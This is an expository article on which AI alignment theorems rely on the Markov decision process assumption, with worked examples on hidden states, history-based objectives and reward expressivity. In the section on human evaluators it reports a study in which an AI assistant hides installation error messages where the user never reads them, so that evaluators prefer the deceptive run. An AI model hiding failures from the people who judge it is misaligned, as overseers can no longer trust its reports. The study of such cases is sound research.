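# Which alignment theorems depend on the Markov decision process assumption

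## Markov decision processes, hidden states and objectives over histories

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action, which earns a reward and moves the world to its next state. MDPs are the usual starting point of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which challenges this starting point, opens with a stock phrase from the field's papers: "Consider a Markov decision process defined by the tuple".

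Much of the mathematics of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, concerns agents in Markov decision processes (MDPs). Some papers state this assumption and discuss its limits, while others introduce it implicitly through a definition. Real agents see only part of the world, and people often care about how a result came about as well as the result itself. Whether a theorem still holds in these cases depends on where its proof uses the MDP assumption.

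Five kinds of alignment theorem are relevant here. Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which most reward functions favour actions that keep many options open, such as staying switched on. Theorems on side-effect penalties concern agents that lose reward for disturbing parts of the world outside their task. Corrigibility theorems give conditions under which an agent does not resist being corrected or shut down. Reward-hacking theorems show when raising the proxy reward an agent is trained on can lower the true reward its designers care about. Identifiability theorems show how much of a reward function unlimited data, such as observed behaviour or human comparisons, would determine.

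### The model and its parts

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. For example, a robot might move between three rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 3, with a charger in room 3. The states are the rooms, and the actions are left and right. A move into an outer wall leaves the robot where it was. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so T(1, right, 2) is 1 if the door between rooms 1 and 2 always opens and 0.8 if it sticks one time in five. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. In this example, it is 1 for each step the robot begins in room 3 and 0 for every other step.

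"Markov" here means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing earlier states would not improve predictions. Suppose a hinge jams after a hundred openings. Two robots in room 2 with different pasts can then have different probabilities for the next state, so the room number is no longer a full state. Adding the number of openings to the state restores the Markov property. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, remarks in a footnote that the Markov assumption involves no loss of generality, since the state can always be expanded to hold the whole past. However, a theorem can lose its content when the state is expanded this way, as the next section explains.

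An agent also needs a way to combine rewards over time. The most common is the discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the total finite. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at each step. The main alternative for a run without end is the long-run average reward per step. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where this choice changes which route is best: three routes give rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step after progressively longer waits. Over five steps the first route is best, with a total of 6 against 0 for the others. With γ = 0.9 the second is slightly better than the third, 59.0 to 58.5. Under the long-run average the third is best, because rewards in any finite opening stretch don't affect the average. In what follows, "state-based reward" means an objective that is a discounted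 sum or a long-run average of rewards for single states or state-action pairs.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses them based only on the current state, not on the history or the time step. For the robot, "always go right" is a stationary policy. The value of a policy at a state is the expected total discounted reward from following it from there. With reliable doors and γ = 0.9, "always go right" has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in room 3, 9 in room 2 and 8.1 in room 1. No policy does better here, even one that uses memory. More generally, every finite MDP with discounting has a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state.

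The same number comes out of a different calculation, and many proofs use this second form. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it reaches each state or state-action pair:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

From room 1, the robot that always goes right has a count of 1 for room 1, 0.9 for room 2 and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for room 3. Multiplying each count by the reward in that room and adding the results gives 8.1 again. In general, because the objective is a sum over single steps, the value of a policy is Σ d(s, a) R(s, a). The counts d(s, a) depend on the policy, the starting state and how actions change the state, but R does not, so we can vary the reward while holding the counts fixed.

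### When the agent cannot see the state

In the same 1998 paper, Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. They model this as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which keeps all four parts of the MDP, including rewards that depend on the state. It adds a set of observations, which the agent receives instead of the state, and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

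The agent could react only to its latest observation, but then it would behave the same way in every state that looks the same. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example where this fails, because two states look identical but require different actions to reach the target. Memory solves the problem. So does choosing at random between the two actions whenever the agent sees that observation, which eventually gets it to the target with probability 1. In a finite MDP with discounting, neither memory nor randomness can improve on the best stationary policy.

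What the agent can remember is its history. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, define this as the complete trace of actions and observations up to the latest observation. That is an action-observation history; a record of the observations alone is an observation history. Either grows without limit. An agent that knows the probabilities in the model can replace the trace with a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states that the history supports. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b, the action a and the observation o:

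b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal, and the agent recognises it on arrival; the other three look the same to it. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in one of the three plain cells, each equally likely, and tries to move east.

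| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, again no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The 0.300 for cell 2 is the chance that the agent started in cell 1 (0.333) times the chance that the move worked (0.9). Seeing no goal rules out cell 3, and dividing the remaining numbers by their total, 0.667, gives the third row. After two moves without seeing the goal, the agent is fairly sure that it is at the east end and should turn round, although both of its observations were the same.

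For a state-based reward, this summary loses nothing. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) states formally that an agent that acts on its belief can match one that acts optimally on the full history. Beliefs also evolve as a Markov process, so every POMDP has a corresponding belief MDP, whose states are beliefs. Not every MDP theorem carries over to the belief MDP, however. The corridor has four cells but a continuum of possible beliefs about them, so a proof for finitely many states does not apply to its belief MDP. POMDPs are also harder to solve. Badings and colleagues note that one can find an optimal policy for an MDP in polynomial time, whereas for POMDPs in general the problem is undecidable.

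### When the human judging the agent cannot see it

Alignment theory must also consider what the human evaluator can observe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of an agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent then trains on that function. The agent may see everything while the person sees very little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In its example, an AI assistant installs graphics software by typing commands, and it can send error messages to a place where the user will never read them. A user who sees a clean log may assume the installation worked, and so prefer the run with the hidden error to the run with the visible one.

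The agent still faces an ordinary MDP here, but the person giving feedback may see only part of what happens. If the person sees everything, the standard model gives the probability that they prefer state sequence x to state sequence y as σ(β(G(x) − G(y))). G is the return, the discounted sum of true rewards along the sequence; σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability; and β measures how reliably the person picks the sequence with the higher return. If they see only part, they compare the sequences' expected returns, based on what they believe happened given what they saw.

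The evaluator holds that belief, which affects the agent only through training, whereas in a POMDP the agent holds the belief state and uses it to choose actions. Both cases are described as partial observability, so a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about the other.

### When the objective covers the whole history

Now let everyone see everything, and suppose the owner of the three-room robot wants it to enter each room once, in order. The robot starts outside the door of room 1. The path 1, 2, 3 succeeds. The path 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 fails, since the robot has entered two rooms twice. Both end with the same move from room 2 to room 3, so a payment for success cannot hang on the present room or the present move alone. (Whether some cleverer set of rewards on states could do the same job is a separate question, which comes later.)

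A history-dependent objective assigns value to whole histories and need not split into rewards for single steps. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) formalise this by making the MDP's reward function depend on the sequence of states so far, while keeping the transitions Markov. One of their examples is a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid earns its reward by going to the coffee machine and then to the office, so its position alone does not determine whether it has earned the reward. Murphy takes the general view that reward functions will need to be non-Markovian, and cites work on the video game Minecraft in which a learned reward model uses a sequence of recent frames to detect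 whether the player has met a goal such as shearing a sheep for wool.

A belief state doesn't solve this problem. The robot can be certain that it is in room 2 and still not know, from that alone, whether it has been there before. The belief state keeps all the information needed for a state-based reward, but it doesn't record whether the robot has already visited the room, which is what the owner cares about.

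### Why each departure needs its own check

The result that some stationary policy is optimal fails when the agent cannot see the state, as the two look-alike states show. It also fails when the objective depends on history. For example, a robot that starts in room 2 and must visit room 1 and then room 3 has to go left the first time it is in room 2 and right the second time. The result does not depend on what the human evaluator can see, because that has no effect on which policy earns the most true reward.

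Lang and colleagues review an identifiability theorem for the case where the person sees everything and the data are unlimited. The person's choices then determine the return of every possible state sequence, up to one added constant. Because the function σ never takes the same value twice, each choice probability reveals the difference between two returns, and the returns can be recovered from these differences. The proof does not depend on what the agent sees or require the return to be a sum over states. The theorem therefore still holds when states are hidden from the agent or the return is not such a sum, the two cases where the result on stationary policies fails. It no longer holds when the person has only a partial view. Lang and colleagues show that in some realistic cases the feedback then leaves an ambiguity that no amount of data removes, even for a learner who knows exactly what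 the person believed.

Hidden states can also lead to objectives over histories. A person watching an installation may change their mind about step 3 because of something they see at step 7. Their score for the run then can't be split into rewards for single steps, even if their true reward depends only on the state, and an agent trained on such scores has a history-dependent objective.

Theorems about MDPs often make other assumptions that are not part of the definition of an MDP. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lists several assumptions that a theory of strong AI cannot make. One is full observability, which fails for a shopper in a supermarket who has to remember what is missing at home. Leike also lists a finite number of states and ergodicity, meaning that the agent can recover from any mistake. An MDP need not satisfy either of these two. For example,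 an MDP can represent a cliff that destroys the robot as a state with no way out. A theorem that fails near cliffs therefore fails because it assumes ergodicity, and it would fail even if the agent observed the full state.

These distinctions matter in practice for AI agents built on language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats preference tuning on single answers as a one-step MDP whose state is the prompt, and an agent that uses tools as acting in a POMDP. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the environment's state consists of databases, workspace files and executable tools, and the agent sees only the observations returned each turn. The shopping agent in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) observes one web page at a time and acts on its history of pages and clicks. Such agents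 cannot see a shop's actual stock, or an edit that a colleague made to a file after the agent last read it. An agent's history grows with every step and so never recurs, as *Position* (2026) notes of histories in general. A theorem about returning to earlier states therefore does not apply directly if histories are taken as the states. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes histories as states, modelling a coding agent as an MDP whose state is everything in its context so far. The person who assigned the work may read only the agent's closing message, and may have asked for things that the final state of the files does not record, such as that the agent ask permission before each deletion.

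## How to check a theorem for dependence on the assumption

The statement of a theorem about MDPs seldom shows which part of the assumption the result depends on, so checking for dependence requires reading the proof. The check has six steps.

1. Split the assumption into parts. "The environment is an MDP" usually bundles several claims: there are finitely many states, transitions are Markov, the agent sees the state, any human who judges the agent sees it too, the reward is state-based, and only stationary policies matter. Many theorems add some structure, such as symmetry between states or the ability to reach every state from every other.
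2. Find the line of the proof that uses each part. If no line uses a part, the theorem holds without it.
3. Restate the theorem with histories or beliefs in place of states.
4. Ask whether the premises of the restated theorem can still hold, and whether its conclusion still rules anything out.
5. Look for a counterexample. Two states that look alike but call for different actions are a good place to start.
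6. Give a verdict.

For step 2, it helps to know what to look for, since a proof often uses a part through its notation alone.

| Part of the assumption | Typical line that uses it |
|---|---|
| Finite states | A count of states or policies, or a smallest value over all states |
| Markov transitions | A probability given the whole history becomes T(s, a, s′) |
| State seen by the agent | The proof builds a policy that does different things in different states |
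| State seen by the human | The human's choice is a function of what really happened |
| State-based reward | A value equals Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), or reward now plus γ times the value of the next state |
| Stationary policies | A maximum runs over maps from states to actions |
| Recurrence, symmetry, reachability | "The agent returns to s", "swap s and s′", "some policy reaches s" |

There are five possible verdicts. A theorem carries over if the restated version is true and has the same content. It carries over with a changed bound if the conclusion survives but a number in it gets worse. It is true but uninformative if the restated version holds only because its premises never apply or its conclusion rules nothing out. It is false without the assumption if there is a counterexample. Otherwise the verdict is "not known". A broken proof only justifies "not known", because another proof may exist.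 A theorem can get different verdicts depending on which part of the assumption is dropped and what replaces the states.

### Can we just enlarge the state?

A serious objection to this whole procedure is that a theorem about MDPs might seem to cover every process already, since, as Murphy remarks, we can always enlarge the state to hold the entire past.

Sometimes it is enough to add a little information to the state. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives the example of classical physics, which is roughly Markov once the state holds the last two observations instead of one. For the three-room robot's jammed hinge, adding a counter to the state was enough. If a small addition makes the process a finite MDP, and the theorem's other premises still hold for this larger MDP, then the theorem applies to it and the check is over.

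Unrolling, which treats each history as a state, is the version that always works. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) uses a form of it to recast the search for the best history-dependent policy as a search for the best Markov policy in an extended MDP. However, the number of states grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that acts for three steps, with two actions that each have one definite outcome, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories, counting the empty one, so the unrolled MDP has 15 states. A run passes through four of them and visits none twice. Over twenty steps there are 2,097,151 states. If each action can lead to either of two observations, three steps produce 85 states.

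The size matters less than what happens to the theorem's vocabulary:

- No state ever recurs, which is fatal to a result on trained agents that relies on recurrent states. Hutter points out that it also rules out any learning method based on how often the agent has visited a state.
- Every policy becomes stationary, since a rule that depends on the whole history now depends only on the current state.
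- Every objective over histories of a fixed length becomes state-based, since we can put the value of each complete history on its final state. A theorem restricted to state-based rewards then has no restriction left, which is the source of a well-known objection to power-seeking results.

Much smaller additions to the state can have some of the same effects. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) turns an MDP whose transition probabilities change over time into an ordinary one by adding the time step to the state. A state such as "room 2 at step 7" can occur at most once in a run, so adding the time step alone removes every recurrent state.

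Using beliefs as states is more compact than using histories, because many histories can lead to the same belief and an agent can return to a belief it held earlier. But the set of beliefs can be infinite, as in the four-cell corridor, and then a proof that counts states, or lists all the policies and picks the best, no longer works. Planning is also hard in practice. Badings and colleagues note that limiting the agent to a finite memory makes the planning problem decidable again, but the resulting policy may be worse than the best one. Even finding the best policy with no memory is NP-hard if the policy may randomise.

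The belief MDP creates a less obvious problem for theorems about rewards. A reward R(s, a) on hidden states becomes Σ b(s) R(s, a) on beliefs, which is linear in the belief b. A bonus for being certain of the current state is a valid reward function on the belief MDP, but no reward on the hidden states produces it. So a theorem about "most reward functions", applied to the belief MDP, covers a much larger class of objectives than the rewards on hidden states, and its conclusion may fail for most of those rewards.

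Hutter also proves something much stronger than the unrolling argument. Take any process at all, with finitely many actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Then there is a way to sort its histories into finitely many groups, and an MDP with those groups as states, such that the best policy for this MDP is nearly optimal for the original process. If "nearly" means within ε of the best possible value, the number of states is at most

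(3 ÷ (ε(1 − γ)³))^|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (out of a maximum value of 10), that comes to nine million states, however complicated the process is. The groups do not even have to form a Markov process themselves.

This shows that some non-Markov problems can also be solved using a small MDP. However, the sorting groups two histories together when each action has about the same optimal value after both. Those values depend on the reward, so the groups do too. The construction therefore doesn't work for theorems that vary the reward while holding the states fixed, such as power-seeking and identifiability theorems. The MDP's transition probabilities are also averages over all the histories in a group, so they need not match what happens after any particular history. The result transfers near-optimal policies but not visit counts or facts about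 which states an agent can reach. Hutter also questions its practical use, since anyone who knew the optimal values needed for the sorting would already know the optimal policy.

The objection succeeds against only some theorems, depending on what each proof requires of its states, which is why step 4 comes after step 3.

### One theorem checked in full

Much of the rest of this subject relies on the theorem that some stationary policy is optimal. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* add that this policy can be deterministic.

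The standard proof for discounted rewards starts from the Bellman equation. If V(s) is the best value obtainable from state s, then

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

with the sum running over next states s′. Take any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side and read off a new guess. The largest error shrinks by a factor of at least γ each time, so repeating this leads to the one function that solves the equation. Now let the policy choose, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. This policy earns V(s) from every s. A policy with memory cannot beat it, because whatever it remembers, it collects some R(s, a) and then continues from some s′, where V(s′) is the most it can get.

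Most parts of the assumption are easy to locate here. The bracket splits the objective into a reward now and a value later, which requires a state-based reward. T and V(s′) do not depend on how the agent got to s or s′, which requires Markov transitions. "Choose, in each state" requires an agent that can tell the states apart. The human evaluator, recurrence, symmetry and reachability do not appear, and stationarity is part of the conclusion.

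Finite states are mostly a convenience. The notes *The Fundamental Theorem* assume them "for simplicity", and the shrinking argument also works for a continuum of beliefs, provided rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and observations. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof of this theorem, which also uses the Bellman equation. Such proofs are useful for step 2 because every hypothesis they use must be stated.

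For step 5, *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a two-state counterexample. The states, X and Y, look identical to the agent. Action A always leads to X, and action B always leads to Y. Moving from one state to the other earns 1, and staying put earns −1. An agent that could see the state would switch every time and earn a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9.

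An agent that reacts only to what it sees now has two deterministic policies, always A and always B. With either one, it at best crosses on its first move and then stays put forever, which earns 1 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 − 9 = −8. If it tosses a fair coin to choose each action, its expected reward is 0 at every step, whatever the state. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B, which makes every move after the first a crossing.

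| Policy | Value if the first move is a crossing | Value if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | −8 | −10 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | 10 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| See the state and cross | 10 | 10 |

The best deterministic memoryless policy thus loses 18 points when it cannot tell two states apart, and the loss grows in proportion to the size of the rewards. Singh and colleagues conclude that methods built for MDPs need not degrade gracefully as the assumption fails. They also show that there may be no stationary policy that is best "from every starting state". In another of their examples, making an action more likely raises the value of starting from one observation and lowers it for another, so "optimal" is undefined until someone specifies where the agent starts.

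Long-run average reward needs a separate check because the proof is different. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives a geometric proof that some deterministic policy is optimal in an MDP. Let p(s, a) be the fraction of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. The average reward is Σ p(s, a) R(s, a), which is linear in these fractions. In an MDP, the possible fractions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A linear function over such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

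When states are hidden, the policy must use the same action probabilities in states that look the same, and the set of possible fractions is generally no longer convex. In the two-state example, an agent that picks A with probability q at every step spends a fraction q² of its time staying in X, (1 − q)² staying in Y and 2q(1 − q) crossing. Its average reward is 2q(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² = −(2q − 1)². As q varies, the fractions trace a curve. The two deterministic policies are its endpoints and earn −1 per step, the worst possible result. The best point on the curve is the middle, at q = ½.

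Randomness doesn't help with every hidden state, though. Montúfar and colleagues describe a system with two look-alike states in which each of two actions brings a large gain in one state and a large loss in the other. A third action brings a moderate loss in both but leads to a state with a large reward. An agent that could see the state would never take the third action, but it may be the best choice for an agent that can't. In general, they prove only that, whatever the reward, at least one of the best policies that react only to the current observation needs a limited amount of randomness, and that the limit depends on how many states share observations.

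The verdicts differ with the restatement:

| Restated version | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, deterministic policy on the latest observation | False without the assumption |
| Hidden states, same kind of policy with limited randomness, compared only with other memoryless policies | Carries over with a changed bound |
| Hidden states, deterministic policy on beliefs | Carries over |
| Hidden states, deterministic policy on histories | True but uninformative |
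| History-dependent objective, policy on the original states | False without the assumption |
| Partial view for the human only | Carries over |

The theorem is more informative with beliefs as states than with histories as states. In the two-state example, the agent knows where it is after its first action, since A always leads to X and B to Y. If it starts with an even chance of X or Y, it needs only three beliefs: unsure, certain of X and certain of Y. The rule "B when certain of X, A when certain of Y, either when unsure" is deterministic and stationary on those beliefs, and it earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With histories as states, the theorem adds only that an optimal agent doesn't need to randomize, because a stationary policy on histories can be any deterministic policy with memory.

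### A theorem that survives hidden states

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its environment behaves. This matters for safety because several proposals for checking an AI system's plans need an accurate model of its environment. The theorem assumes an MDP with no reward function and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent is given goals, each a sequence of items such as "reach s, take action a there, then land in s′ on the next step". A goal's depth is the number of items in its sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to some depth n with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

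The proof recovers a transition probability p = T(s, a, s′) by offering the agent a choice. Both options ask it to take action a in state s a fixed number of times, returning to s in between. One succeeds if the outcome is s′ at most r times and the other if it is s′ more often than that. The two options require different first actions, so the agent's first move shows which it considers easier. With ten trials and p = 0.3, the "at most r" option has a 38% chance of success for r = 2 and 65% for r = 3. An optimal agent therefore switches options between these two values, which places p near 0.3. For an imperfect agent the switch is less sharp, and the error in the estimate is at most

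√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

History-dependent objectives cause no difficulty here, because these goals already depend on history and the policies may use it. The proof does depend on full observability, which Richens and colleagues list as a limitation. One lemma builds a policy for returning to s, using a tree of states with s at the root. In each state, the policy takes the action most likely to move it one branch closer to s. An agent that cannot tell the states apart cannot follow this policy, and the proof relies on it to show that the success probabilities are exactly those of repeated independent trials.

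Even when the agent sees everything, step 4 raises the question of whether its failure rate can stay fixed as n grows. According to the formula, any fixed failure rate below 1 gives an arbitrarily accurate model if n is large enough. But *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also assumes full observability, proves that some agents cannot keep their failure rate fixed. If a policy is deterministic, suboptimal, and reacts only to the current state and the goal, then for every δ below 1, its failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem is still true for such an agent at any fixed depth, but its premise eventually fails as n increases without limit. This argument does not apply to agents with memory. The premise may also be stricter than necessary in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that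 failed completely on some goals, and still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) repairs the proof for hidden states by replacing the policy that walks back to s with one that ignores its observations and moves uniformly at random. There are finitely many states and each is reachable from every other, so with probability 1 the random walk eventually reaches s and takes action a there. The next state is then s′ with probability p, as before. The probability of a run no longer depends on what the agent observed, so the observation probabilities sum to 1 and drop out of the calculation. The rest of the argument then holds.

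The verdict is "carries over with a changed bound". The failure rate must now be below ½, and the error bound is looser. For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound rises from 0.075 to 0.121 for goals of depth 101, and from 0.024 to 0.032 for goals of depth 1,001. The bound loosens because Cifuentes first extends the theorem to agents that may act at random, which are harder to read because a coin flip between the two options reveals nothing. Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds with hidden states.

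The result is surprising because it covers environments in which every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, which the agent cannot see, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. Only the first decision takes intelligence, because the agent must know p to judge which option is more likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to know anything else about getting around in the world.

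The repair could fail for goals with deadlines, because wandering at random is optimal only when there is no deadline. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for time might make the theorem false, and real agents work under limits on time and cost. Both versions also require every state to be reachable from every other, which isn't true if the agent can delete a file that has no backup.

The wording of the goals matters just as much. Goals may refer to what the agent observes. For example, a coding agent's goal might be to produce a log without errors instead of a working installation. If all observations are identical, an agent can be optimal on every such goal while knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, so the theorem is false in that case. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover when the observations are partly informative.

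## What a reward on states can and cannot express

Most alignment theorems about MDPs assume a state-based reward. The usual justification is Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies goals in finite MDPs that no state-based reward can express.

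### Three meanings of "task"

In their set-up, a designer has a task in mind and looks for a reward function that will get a reward-maximising agent to do it. The task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give every acceptable policy a higher value, from the starting state, than every other policy. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to tie.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The policies' values must follow the ordering.
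- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Their discounted returns must follow the ordering.

Abel and colleagues list their assumptions openly, including finitely many states, deterministic stationary policies and a discount factor fixed in advance.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a task as an ordering of policies, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy and the reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. If a task were just one desired policy, the paper points out, it would be trivial to find a reward that makes that policy optimal, at least if the policy is deterministic and stationary. A reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise, is always enough.

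The three-room robot shows the difference. Its owner wants it to enter each room once, in order. A reward of 1 for each step in room 3 makes the right route optimal. With γ = 0.9, a robot that doubles back once on the way still earns 81% of the maximum and one that never leaves room 1 earns nothing, although the owner considers both failures.

### A task that no state-based reward captures

Abel and colleagues' main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might alternate between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen, and turn on either a red or a blue lamp in each. Its owner wants the rooms lit in different colours and doesn't mind which room gets which colour.

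With γ = 0.9, the visit counts are 5.26 for the kitchen and 4.74 for the hall, whatever the robot does with the lamps. The value of choosing red in the kitchen and blue in the hall is therefore

V(red, blue) = 5.26 R(kitchen, red) + 4.74 R(hall, blue)

The other three policies have values of the same form. Adding up the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding up the values of the two unacceptable ones:

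V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no state-based reward captures the task. The argument depends on writing a value as visit counts times rewards. It also works for long-run average reward, with the fraction of time spent in each room replacing the visit counts.

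Abel and colleagues add that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help. Their general theorem is that, for each of the three forms of task, some environment has a task that no state-based reward captures. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a review, informally restates this as holding in every finite environment. That claim is stronger than the original theorem and is false for an environment with one state, where every set of acceptable policies has a reward that captures it.

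To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues used an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common under the stricter version and when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The lamp task is therefore not an isolated case, but these results don't show how often people's actual goals are inexpressible, because people don't choose goals by picking policies at random.

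### The axiom that makes rewards add up

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They do not assume an MDP. The agent receives observations, the environment may depend on the whole past, and a goal is a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They show that a reward for single steps can represent the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

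| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks any two options or is indifferent between them | Holding that justice and mercy can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring each of three cities to the next, in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options equally with the same third option doesn't change their ranking | Maximising profit while keeping the chance of a data leak at or below 1% |
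| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk to life, however small, for money |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two options multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Lighting two rooms in different colours |

The data-leak goal violates independence. A plan that earns 10 but has a 2% chance of a leak exceeds the limit, so it ranks below a safe plan that earns 5. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the company carries out its plan or does nothing. The risky plan then has a 1% chance of a leak, which is within the limit, and its expected earnings are 5, against 2.5 for the safe plan, so the ranking reverses.

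The first four axioms guarantee that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function u over histories. One can always turn u into rewards by setting the reward at each step to the change in u, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Write t for a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and t·A for option A with t added at the front. The axiom says that

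u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Then u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A), which is a reward for the first step plus a discounted value for the rest. Applying the same equation to each later step gives a discounted sum of rewards. The discount may depend on what happens in a step but not on when the step occurs, which rules out some of the discounting patterns discussed later in the section on recovering a reward from behaviour.

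The past may change how much better one continuation is than another, but it must not change which one is better. The lamp task breaks this rule because blue in the hall is better after red in the kitchen but worse after blue in the kitchen.

There is little reason to think that an advanced agent should satisfy the fifth axiom. Suppose a coding agent must ask permission before it deletes a file. Deleting is better than not deleting if the answer was yes, and worse if it was no. If the answer is still on the screen when the agent acts, a reward on the current observation can capture this. If the answer has scrolled off the screen, the goal violates the axiom, even though it is just as reasonable as before.

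The standard defence of the first four axioms is that an agent that violates them will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem establishes this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals that involve incomparable values. Even if this defence holds for the first four axioms, it doesn't extend to the fifth, because an agent that violates only that one still maximises expected utility over histories.

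### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate look at three kinds of task that designers often want.

There is a proof that when a designer wants to balance several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ordering of policies only if that ordering comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose that at each step an agent can give one unit to either of two users, and the designer wants the user with the lower expected discounted total to get as much as possible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always serving the same user leaves the other with 0, while tossing a fair coin at each step gives both an expected 5, so the designer prefers the coin. Under any single reward, the value of the coin policy is the average of the values of always serving the first user and always serving the second, so it can't be higher than both.

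A reward on states also cannot express "safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker", except in degenerate cases. In a finite MDP, a large enough weight on safety produces the right optimal policy. But a very slightly less safe and much faster policy can still score higher than a safe, slow one, which matters if training stops short of the optimum.

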